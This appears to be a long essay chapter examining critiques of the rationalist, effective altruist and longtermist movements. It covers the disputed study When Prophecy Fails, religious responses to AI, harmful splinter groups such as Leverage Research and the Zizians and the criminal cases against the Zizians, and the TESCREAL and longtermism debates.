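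### When a prophecy fails

The best-known study of what believers do after a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists and their paid observers posed as believers to join the group. When no saucers or flood came, Martin reported a new message saying that God had called off the disaster because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began looking for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the evidence. He argued that converting others relieves this discomfort because their agreement makes the belief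 seem true again.

Much of the story in *When Prophecy Fails* appears to be wrong, which makes it weaker evidence that failed AI forecasts would only make the community more fervent. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with the researchers' notes, which had only recently become available, and with magazines of the time. Kelly found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. One leading member, the physician Charles Laughead, had published letters about the prophecy, and Martin said that aliens had told her to spread the news.

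The researchers had also helped to produce the behaviour they described. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he voiced doubts and walked out. Laughead followed him and gave a passionate speech about keeping faith. Riecken then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote down the message about the light. Another observer faked messages from aliens.

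Afterwards the group broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. She had a long career as a spiritual teacher, and 24 volumes of her teachings neither defend nor describe the failed prophecy. Kelly also cites four later studies of other groups, none of which found that a failed prophecy made believers recruit harder.

Scholars of religion had drawn a broader lesson from the original book. J. Gordon Melton thought that failed prophecies tended to strengthen millennial groups. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, he described such groups as convinced that they are key figures in a cosmic history about to reach a turning point, which is close to how some longtermists see themselves. Kelly re-examined Melton's five examples and found that two groups had disintegrated at once, a third had lost many members, and nobody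 could verify what had become of a fourth. Groups that survive are also easier to study than groups that vanish, so scholars had probably overestimated how many survive.

Kelly's findings do not show that people simply give up their beliefs when they are wrong. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the flood did not come, and that the book's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. Melton's article opens with a 1985 message, credited to the pseudonym the book gave Martin, that still involves aliens and again warns of fires and floods, but without giving a date.

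An AI forecaster who postpones a date but still expects superintelligence might be doing the same, depending on what else supports the expectation. Martin had only further messages from aliens, whereas a forecaster can point to what the latest models do, and critics can examine the same models.

Rationalists had relied on the disputed book themselves. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post discussing Kelly's work, notes that his findings have implications for Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", which uses the book as a source. Yudkowsky argued that when events contradict a group's beliefs, its moderates leave first and the remaining members become more extreme, and he presented this as a warning about how communities like LessWrong can go wrong. Pointing out a weak source in the founder's work is a good sign, although members would find it much harder to give up one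 of his central claims about AI.

### What religious critics object to

Religious critics have less reason than atheists to use "religion" as an insult, and some of their criticism is more precise. In *What Silicon Valley’s New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong* (Christianity Today, 2024), the Dutch Reformed theologian Maaike Harmsen finds much to admire in effective altruists, who give away a tenth of their income and plan for people who are not yet born. She compares this to the biblical duty of stewardship and thinks it could correct Christians who care only about saving souls.

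Harmsen complains that these movements make happiness the purpose of life and treat the world's troubles as technical problems, when some of them need a change of heart. In one of Jesus's parables, a shepherd leaves 99 sheep to look for one that is lost. Harmsen writes that this makes no sense by the standards of effective altruism. MacAskill could answer that wellbeing is only his provisional measure of the good. But the parable still conflicts with effective altruism, because effective altruists ask where an hour of the shepherd's time would do the most good, and the point of the parable is that he looks for the lost sheep without asking this.

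Pope Leo XIV has given AI more attention than any other religious leader. His first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, concerns the protection of the human person in an age of AI. Church leaders had been holding talks with Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade before the Vatican presented it. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US Catholic bishops (USCCB), reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation on 25 May. Olah described finding states inside AI models that work somewhat like joy, fear and grief. Nixon, the start-up founder who compared AI to the Second Coming, thought this far more spiritual than anything the pope had said.

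Some Christians see restraint on AI as the greater danger, among them the investor Peter Thiel, who has lectured on the Antichrist. Pope Leo takes the opposite view. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, points out in the Jesuit magazine America that Leo was talking about a pause long before the public argument over one in September. The title of his encyclical suggests that he worries more about human dignity than about extinction, so he is not simply repeating Yudkowsky. But his concern doesn't fit well with the claim that fear of AI is a substitute for lost faith, since a pope presumably still has his faith.

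## The word "cult" and the groups it fits

Critics who call rationalism a religion mostly object to its members' beliefs, whereas people who call a group a cult are accusing it of mistreating people. The cult charge is more serious because several small groups that grew out of the rationalist community harmed their members, and prosecutors accuse people from one of them of murder.

### Why scholars avoid the word

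Most scholars of new religions avoid the word "cult". It once meant any system of worship, but since the 1970s, when worried parents campaigned against groups such as the Unification Church, it has implied danger and brainwashing. People who use it have usually condemned a group before describing it. In the 1980s, the sociologist Eileen Barker cast doubt on the idea of brainwashing when she found that the great majority of people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in Britain never joined. Scholars tend to write "new religious movement" instead of "cult", but that term hardly suits a research organisation or a festival camp. "High-demand group" is more useful here, meaning a group that claims most of its members' time, loyalty and private life.

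An outsider can look for four signs of such a group:

- Members lose touch with people outside it.
- It controls their housing and work, so that leaving would cost them both.
- It keeps secrets from the public or from its own members.
- Nobody can safely challenge its leader or its doctrine.

These are all matters of degree. Monasteries and army units show several of them, and many monks and soldiers are glad to belong.

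### An investigation by a member

The fullest account of such groups among rationalists is Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, though some of these groups seem to have done no harm. Brennan calls the harmful ones "wildly dysfunctional" to avoid arguing about definitions. The article draws on interviews with ten people associated with groups including Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians, and on conversations with others who knew the community in its early years.

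Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. They would probably not have spoken so frankly to a stranger. But Brennan also has friends in the community and a stake in its reputation. The ten people interviewed were spread over several groups, so there were only a few witnesses to each.

### Leverage Research

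Leverage Research was an independent organisation whose staff tried to build a complete theory of the mind, which they called Connection Theory. In "charting", they drew diagrams of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, hoping this would help the person solve their problems. In "belief reporting", someone resolved to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if they had only been irritated that day.

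When Connection Theory turned out to be incomplete, Leverage's researchers tried bodywork and other alternative practices. They began to think mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many came to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Eventually, even deciding whose turn it was to collect the groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about demons and magic. The group then split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

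Researchers at Leverage lived together to save money, and they usually socialised and dated within the organisation. Leverage handled their meals, transport and post. It looked after people who had mental health crises during "debugging", long sessions in which a trainer worked through someone's psychological problems. Some people found themselves helpless when they left. Research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups could not act as a check on the rest.

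Leverage therefore clearly showed the first three signs, but it had no all-powerful leader. Former members told Brennan that nobody in particular was to blame. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be unable to sleep because of panic attacks brought on by sessions she had undergone herself. Conditions also varied widely, and the people developing a cryptocurrency called Reserve had a much more normal time than those who spent their days on debugging.

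### Black Lotus

Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its members borrowed a metaphysical system from the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. They hoped this system would let them cut through social norms and take charge of their lives. Dill supposedly understood it best, which gave him a lot of control over the others. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves, and that men act mostly to get sex and women mostly to get resources for their children. When an outsider was popular, Dill would find or invent a way that person was exploiting weaker people.

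If a follower objected to something Dill did, Dill discussed it with several others. If, say, three of four told him he was in the wrong, he would send the fourth to talk to the objector. He also convinced some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and so no amount of their time, money or emotional energy was too much to spend on him. Brennan describes Dill as an alleged rapist. One interviewee thought Dill's cynical ideology did even more harm than the sexual boundary violations and coerced drug-taking, because it took so long to trust anyone afterwards.

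Another member had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He found that he was good at running a team of a dozen people. A third remembered wonderful experiences at Black Lotus when Dill was away. Removing Dill might have saved Black Lotus, whereas removing the leader of Leverage would have done little for that group.

### The Zizians

Outsiders call a small, loose group around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, the "Zizians". WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes them as very bright young computer scientists, apparently united by radical views on veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. They had mixed with the Bay Area rationalists before breaking away. According to SFist (2025), Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality said LaSota gathered vulnerable, isolated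 people, mostly trans women, and manipulated them, partly by depriving them of food and sleep.

Little is known for certain about the group's daily life, because it has no known former members and people who join tend to drop their old friends. Some lived as tenants on a property in Vallejo, California. LaSota and two others were living in box trucks in the Maryland woods when police arrested them in February 2025. The group practised a form of meditation based on the belief that half of the brain can sleep while the other half stays awake.

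Brennan attributes the violence mainly to decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. The Zizians had argued for years for an obscure version of it in which one should always escalate when threatened. This policy has some logic, because nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to fight back at any cost, but it can deter only people who know about it. A landlord who wants his rent or an officer making a traffic stop does not know about it, so following the policy starts a fight.

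Brennan's best evidence is the case of Maximilian Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog before he allegedly killed a man. If so, Salamon's account of manipulation cannot explain it. But Brennan's explanation assumes that the accused did what prosecutors allege, and did it for philosophical reasons.

News reports usually link the Zizians to six deaths, including those of two members. According to Open Vallejo (2025), tenants allegedly stabbed their landlord, Curtis Lind, in November 2022, two days before he was due to evict them for not paying rent. Lind shot and killed one of them, a Zizian named Emma Borhanian. On New Year's Eve, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind survived the stabbing, but someone killed him in January 2025, a few months before he was to testify about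 it. Days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a Zizian, died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont.

All seven surviving suspects were in jail awaiting trial in early 2026, and the cases have moved slowly. The Washington Examiner's *'Zizian' suspect to represent self at trial* (2026) reported in January that the trial over the first attack on Lind had been postponed to August. In June, VTDigger (2026) reported new murder charges in Pennsylvania. The latest report is Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026).

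| Accused | Main charges | Latest reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind; murder of Borhanian | Trial postponed to August 2026; Dao's fitness to stand trial unresolved | Washington Examiner |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | Awaiting trial, early 2026 | WHYY |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland | No trial date, June 2026 | VTDigger |
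| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents; gun and drug offences | Murder charges filed in June 2026 | VTDigger |
| Daniel Blank | Gun and drug offences, trespassing | Charges pending, June 2026 | VTDigger |
| Jack LaSota | Gun and drug offences, trespassing; possessing guns as a fugitive | Will represent herself in the federal gun case, November 2026 | Fenton |

No court is known to have convicted any of the seven over the deaths, and none of the charges reported against LaSota is for a killing. Her federal indictment concerns several guns, including a .50-calibre rifle (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition as a Fugitive*). Lind shot Borhanian, but prosecutors hold Dao and Leatham responsible for her death and have charged them with murder (Courthouse News, 2025). Youngblut pleaded not guilty in September 2025 and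 could face execution if convicted (VTDigger, 2025). The Pennsylvania prosecutor says he is certain that Michelle Zajko was in the house and arranged her parents' deaths, but he does not claim to know who fired and admits he has no "smoking gun".

Zajko denies killing them. In a letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), she wrote, "My friends and I aren't a murder cult". LaSota's lawyers also reject the labels "Zizian" and "cult", according to Courthouse News' *Lawyers for Jack 'Ziz' LaSota seek competency review*.

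The press calls the group a cult but has not settled on what kind. In January 2026 the Washington Examiner called it transgender and "death-obsessed". By October the same paper had published Cathell's *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (2026), which describes the members as sharing one mission, to stop the rise of AI. Yet the people they are accused of killing or attacking were a landlord, a married couple and a border agent, none of whom was building AI.

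### Why some groups went wrong

Brennan traces part of the trouble to Yudkowsky's Sequences, which imply that there is an art of thinking better and that people who learn it will become brilliant, happy and part of a small elite who shape humanity's future. Several interviewees called this the raw material for a cult. Some newcomers want a trustworthy authority to perfect them and give them a role in saving the world, and they are disappointed to meet ordinary people whose techniques come from introductory statistics and a good therapy workbook.

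The promise appeals most to people with serious problems, who are also the least able to leave a bad group. Many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised or struggling to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people were especially likely to be among them, because their families often cut them off and a group that accepts them can feel safe.

Two rationalist virtues add to the danger. "Taking ideas seriously" means noticing everything a belief implies and acting on it, and "agency" means pursuing one's goals even if that requires breaking rules. Most people with odd beliefs behave conventionally anyway, which protects them when the beliefs are wrong. Rationalists who practise both give up that protection. People who distrust ordinary experts also don't always think for themselves. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan, "They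 do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

Some interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong. A large enough benefit can seem to excuse any harm, and Dill justified his demands this way. Preventing human extinction is a far larger benefit than curing one man's depression, so it could seem to excuse even greater harm. Consequentialists can reply that Dill's followers miscalculated the benefits and harms, but people inside such a group are poorly placed to check the calculation. Brennan suggests ruling out some acts, such as murder, however good the argument for them seems.

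Brennan also advises trusting an argument less the longer and more abstract it is. If an argument has ten steps and each is 90 per cent likely to be true given the ones before, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). Brennan is particularly wary of arguments that something matters so much that nothing else does. That warning is awkward for the wider community, since some of its members talk about AI in this way.

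Many academics who study abusive groups think sleep deprivation, threats and isolation matter more than beliefs. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause in their groups. Their view deserves weight because they were there, but they had also joined a movement that prizes ideas, so they may have been inclined to look for the cause in ideas.

Brennan learned most by asking what people did all day. People in or close to harmful groups recalled constant discussion of one another's psychology, including tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of selfish intentions. People from healthier groups, such as Benton House, the first rationalist group house, remembered learning to drive, getting their first programming job, writing blog posts and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

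As in the groups that went wrong, the residents of Benton House lived together and thought the future depended on their work. Mike Blume arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed, and got himself out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to program, and now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. His story suggests that neither vulnerable members nor grand beliefs are enough to make a group harmful.

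Brennan thinks outside goals made the difference, because people can check whether a program runs but not whether a psychological "debugging" session has removed a demon. The Center for Applied Rationality also worked on people's minds, and at times blurred the line between teaching, management and therapy. But it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that did not seem to help.

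The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already miserable or quarrelling have more to talk about. The contrast within Leverage is better evidence, because its research groups shared an employer and had much the same surroundings. Even there, the most troubled people may have been drawn to the most psychological work.

Other rationalists sometimes made the isolation worse. Leverage's staff had to defend or apologise for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer. Brennan advises people with a friend in such a group to stay in touch and talk about ordinary things. The advice is sensible, but a community also has to warn newcomers about dangerous people, and its warnings will make everyone around those people less welcome.

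### Sexual misconduct in the wider community

Allegations of sexual misconduct extend well beyond these small groups. In February 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in Time magazine that seven women connected to effective altruism described experiences ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. A month later Ellen Huet reported in Bloomberg Businessweek on harassment and abuse among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers, based on interviews with eight women. Some women blamed a culture in which the same people worked, lived and slept together, which could make it risky to refuse or report an influential man.

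The Centre for Effective Altruism had a community health team to handle complaints before the Time article appeared. After the article, a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre identified himself as the man in one of the accounts, apologised and resigned, and the charity commissioned an outside investigation. The team had known about the incident for more than a year. Neither article can show whether misconduct is more common in these communities than in other male-dominated fields. But the trustee's case shows that a complaints team is of limited use if people with power over the organisation do not learn what it knows.

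### From the groups to the whole community

Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that rationalism "incubated" abusive experiments, and that the public should know this history before trusting the movement's alumni on AI. The first claim has some support. Salamon has admitted that rationalist meetups were unintentionally a perfect breeding ground for the Zizians, and Brennan's interviewees could link particular harms to ideas they had met in the community. Yudkowsky put more of the blame on the people who came, telling The New York Times that early rationalists had thought it important to tolerate weird people, and that some of those people "turned out to be genuinely crazy".

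None of this makes the whole community a high-demand group. Most respondents to the LessWrong census had never been to a meetup. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky, whom critics usually cast as the leader, has kept out of community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Greg Epstein, the Harvard chaplain, told The New York Times that the movement would not need to be much more "cult-y" to count as a cult, given the billions at stake and its effect on lives around the world. But money and influence give the movement power over outsiders, not the power over members that the word "cult" describes.

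Nobody knows whether rationalists form harmful groups unusually often. To find out, a researcher would have to count the groups and their members, then do the same for similar people outside the community, such as other young people in the Bay Area who are keen on self-improvement. Brennan notes that many groups in the Bay Area, rationalist or not, become obsessed with psychology. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else but get more attention, because a murder with an unusual philosophical justification is more interesting to read about than an ordinary one. Even if this is right, the community could prevent some harm by promising newcomers less and telling them how few will get jobs in AI safety.

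The question of association came up again after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 10 April 2026. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a man from Texas. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that detectives were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him. In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing, and the public learned more about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). These facts do not establish any tie between Moreno-Gama and the rationalist or longtermist communities. Proof that he feared AI would not establish one either, because far more people fear AI than have read LessWrong.

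## The argument that they share one dangerous ideology

Critics of the movements' ideas do not need to show that anyone joined a cult, because people can share an ideology without ever meeting. In the neutral sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs about how the world works and how people should change it. Critics often use the word in a stronger sense, for beliefs that protect a powerful group by making its interests look like everybody's. The people who hold such beliefs may be entirely sincere.

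Critics who say the movements share one dangerous ideology make three different charges. The first is that the movements descend from the same disreputable source. The second is that their members now believe the same things. The third is that, whatever their members believe, the movements strengthen the same companies and draw attention away from the same victims. Evidence for one charge often doesn't support the others.

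### The TESCREAL argument

Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the research institute DAIR, made the best-known version of the argument in a 2024 paper in First Monday. They start with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stated goal of several leading AI companies. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test one as undefined as AGI. Evaluators can, however, test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, though no set of tests covers everything people might do with it.

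Gebru and Torres argue that people treat such a system as an obvious goal because of seven movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* summarises their account of each movement.

| Movement | Beginning | Central idea | Link that Gebru and Torres stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to overcome human limits | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, led the British Eugenics Society |
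| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order can expand without limit | Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active in it in the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will transform the world | Yudkowsky founded an institute devoted to it |
| Cosmism | 2010 | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Its author, Ben Goertzel, popularised the term AGI |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky founded LessWrong |
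| Effective altruism | 2011 | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | The far future matters most | It builds on Bostrom's estimates of future digital people |

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements grew out of one another, and that the oldest grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The movements share members and donors, who also helped set up the companies racing to build AGI. Gebru and Torres conclude that the movements' beliefs drive much of the race and that the eugenicists' prejudices survive in it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that those building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for the harm they do. The paper ends by urging a return to systems with a defined purpose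 that engineers can test.

### The charge of eugenics

The link to Huxley is well documented. An account from the University of Fribourg calls him an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism, though it dates his use of the word to 1951. In 1962 he told a symposium that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning declining in genetic quality, and called for new techniques of human reproduction.

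Most people now condemn eugenics because governments forced it on their citizens. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people under a law it repealed only in 1979. Modern transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements, and Gebru and Torres regard this as a second wave of eugenics. A transhumanist can answer that someone who takes a drug to live longer is not forcing anything on anyone. But ranking people by their supposed genetic quality is objectionable even without force, and critics have found recent examples of such ranking.

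In the 1990s Bostrom sent the Extropian mailing list an email claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people. When it came to light in 2023, he apologised for a racial slur in it but, according to Torres's Truthdig essay *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, did not withdraw the claim. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom lists "dysgenic" pressures but also notes that IQ scores had been rising. The scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested took points away from people with an IQ below 120, and from people who worked on global poverty or climate change.

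This is serious evidence against Bostrom and whoever designed the scoring system, but little evidence against a donor who buys bednets. Effective altruism's founding argument, Singer's drowning child, does not depend on anybody's intelligence, and the movement's first organisation asked people to give to the poor.

In an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues instead that effective altruism came out of AI circles from the start. Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009, and Yudkowsky had used the phrase "effective altruism" in 2007. These contacts are evidence of influence, but they do not show that Ord started a pledge against poverty because he was thinking about AI. The charge of common ancestry therefore holds for transhumanism and its close relatives, and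 partly for rationalism through Yudkowsky, but it is weak for effective altruism. Even where the charge holds, a shared origin cannot show that a present-day belief is false, just as the religious roots of ideas about the apocalypse cannot.

### The same people and the same money

The overlap of people and funders is the best-supported part of the paper. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, and invested in DeepMind after its founders approached him around the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn also backed DeepMind early. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

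How much agreement this implies depends on who counts as a "TESCREAList". Torres's Truthdig essay first defines the term as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone linked to more than one. By the later definition, a LessWrong reader who gives to malaria charities qualifies even if they think space settlement is absurd. That definition covers more people, but meeting it shows very little about what a person believes.

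The money also explains the start of the race better than its present speed. Someone who already expected superintelligence had a reason to fund DeepMind in 2010, long before ChatGPT showed there was a mass market. But by 2023, Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI, more than 300 times the $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy. By then, even a company with no views about posthumans would have had ample reason to join the race.

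Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers the ideologies no less important. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of two essays about AGI, traces AGI to decisions by particular firms and investors, and argues that the essays present those decisions as the next stage of human history. On this view, talk of destiny mostly makes a commercial choice look inevitable. Both explanations can be true, since a founder can believe in the destiny and want the money, but the commercial one doesn't depend on the ideologies being descended from eugenics.

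### Yudkowsky and Andreessen under one label

Critics who allege a shared ideology have to explain how the same label fits both Yudkowsky, who wants governments to halt AI development, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to go faster. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a time.

Torres answers that both men see advanced technology as the way to a magnificent future among the stars and disagree only about whether AI will kill everyone first. One piece of evidence is Yudkowsky's reply when someone asked him how many people could die to prevent AGI. He said that enough should survive to rebuild the population, because then there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday".

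In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of this answer. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. An outsider needs to know these shared assumptions to follow the argument. But they don't give Republicans and Democrats the same politics, and Brennan thinks Torres makes this kind of mistake. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

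People who agree about the value of the future can also support opposite policies. Andreessen argues, in a passage quoted by *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". Some accelerationists add that humanity loses a galaxy it could have settled with every year of delay. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) replies that humanity would lose all of those galaxies if it went extinct.

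A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach and a year's delay puts one of them out of reach. The delay then loses a billionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion. Somebody who cares about the cosmos as much as any accelerationist should therefore wait, unless they think that the danger is practically zero or that waiting would not reduce it. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about the danger, even if they share a dream of expanding into space.

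The label also groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen, even though Yudkowsky is closer to his critic Torres on the most urgent practical question, which is whether to halt AI research. Torres supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the futures imagined by Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen and DAIR. It finds that the institute's centres on a threat to human survival, Andreessen's on growth without limit, and DAIR's on a fairer distribution of power. The people grouped under the label do share some background assumptions, but they disagree about what should be done.

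Brennan's defence also goes too far in claiming that the dispute over whether AI or climate change matters more is really about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Philosophy matters when a disaster would kill billions but leave survivors. Someone who counts only people alive today would think the death of seven billion people nearly as bad as the death of all eight billion, but a strong longtermist could think extinction thousands of times worse because it would also prevent every later generation.

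### Longtermism and the people who pay for it

Crary had already attacked this way of reasoning in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), without grouping longtermism with other movements. In her account, longtermists treat wellbeing as something an impartial observer could add up across all places and times. They also reject the "intuition of neutrality", the view that adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Future lives then outweigh almost everything else, and Crary objects that this makes the suffering climate change already causes look unimportant. One of her examples is MacAskill's guess that some people would survive even 15 degrees of warming, which may be true but is little comfort to anyone who cares about those who would die.

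Her deeper objection is that the method cannot detect injustice. Someone who wants to understand why a people is poor needs to know its history, including who took its land and who still benefits, and a sum of wellbeing leaves this out. This is part of what philosophers call the institutional critique of effective altruism, which holds that the movement relieves suffering but leaves in place the power structures that cause it. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* quotes Crary describing a philosophy for "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". She thinks this makes it attractive to billionaires, who can see themselves as the world's rescuers without asking how they became so rich.

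Effective altruists reply that nothing in their principles prevents them from funding a political movement if it would do more good than bednets. Crary answers that their abstract method leaves them unable to judge such movements. Her claim seems too strong, because historical knowledge can inform an estimate of what a campaign would achieve. But people who look for measurable results will tend to choose projects that are easy to measure, so the criticism is more convincing about effective altruists' practice than about their principles. The movement now works to change laws on AI. It has shown much less interest in redistributing wealth, which would be an awkward cause for organisations that depend on one couple's fortune.

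Crary also finds a racist strain in longtermist thinking. Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis argued that saving lives in rich countries is substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that those lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. A theory that values living people mainly for their effect on later ones can lead to conclusions like the thesis's original one. However, the movement's largest donors did not follow that argument, as their malaria grants show.

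In her 2026 talk Crary went further and called longtermism the main ideology that AI companies use to present their work as philanthropy. She quotes Musk as saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." This is good evidence about Musk, but people who want the companies to stop are not helping them present their work that way. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) concludes that longtermism can either prompt criticism of the push for AGI or reinforce that push. Critics who claim a common political effect therefore need evidence about who is using longtermism and for what.

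Crary also questioned whether language models would ever become agents. That part of the talk already looks dated, since leading models now finish day-long software tasks. She defines agency as the ability to step back and ask what one ought to do, so she could say that models still lack it. But a system does not need that ability to take somebody's job or escape its developers' control.

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, combines the moral objection with a scientific one in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence, space colonies and an escape from death are implausible and distract from problems on Earth. If he is right about space, Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ future digital people fails. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious calculation and the case for AI safety would still hold, because neither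 depends on settling space.

### Who decides for humanity

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the study of extinction is worthwhile but object to the small group that dominates it. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2024) calls the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists of any kind, and total utilitarians are a fraction of those. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men.

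These values affect what researchers count as a risk. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Ord tries to avoid choosing a future in advance by proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can protect humanity's potential without some idea of what it is.

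They also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves cause harm. Frightened governments tend to take powers and keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the threat of sudden nuclear war led it to give the president sole authority to order a launch. Governments could use fear of extinction to justify far more. Bostrom has argued that preventing some future catastrophes might require surveillance of everyone, a system that an authoritarian state would welcome.

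In the first version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2021) proposed separating the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures are good, and making the field's policy recommendations more democratic. They also criticise the field for treating new technology as unstoppable and neglecting bans and moratoriums. That criticism has been weaker since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems and Yudkowsky called for a much longer halt.

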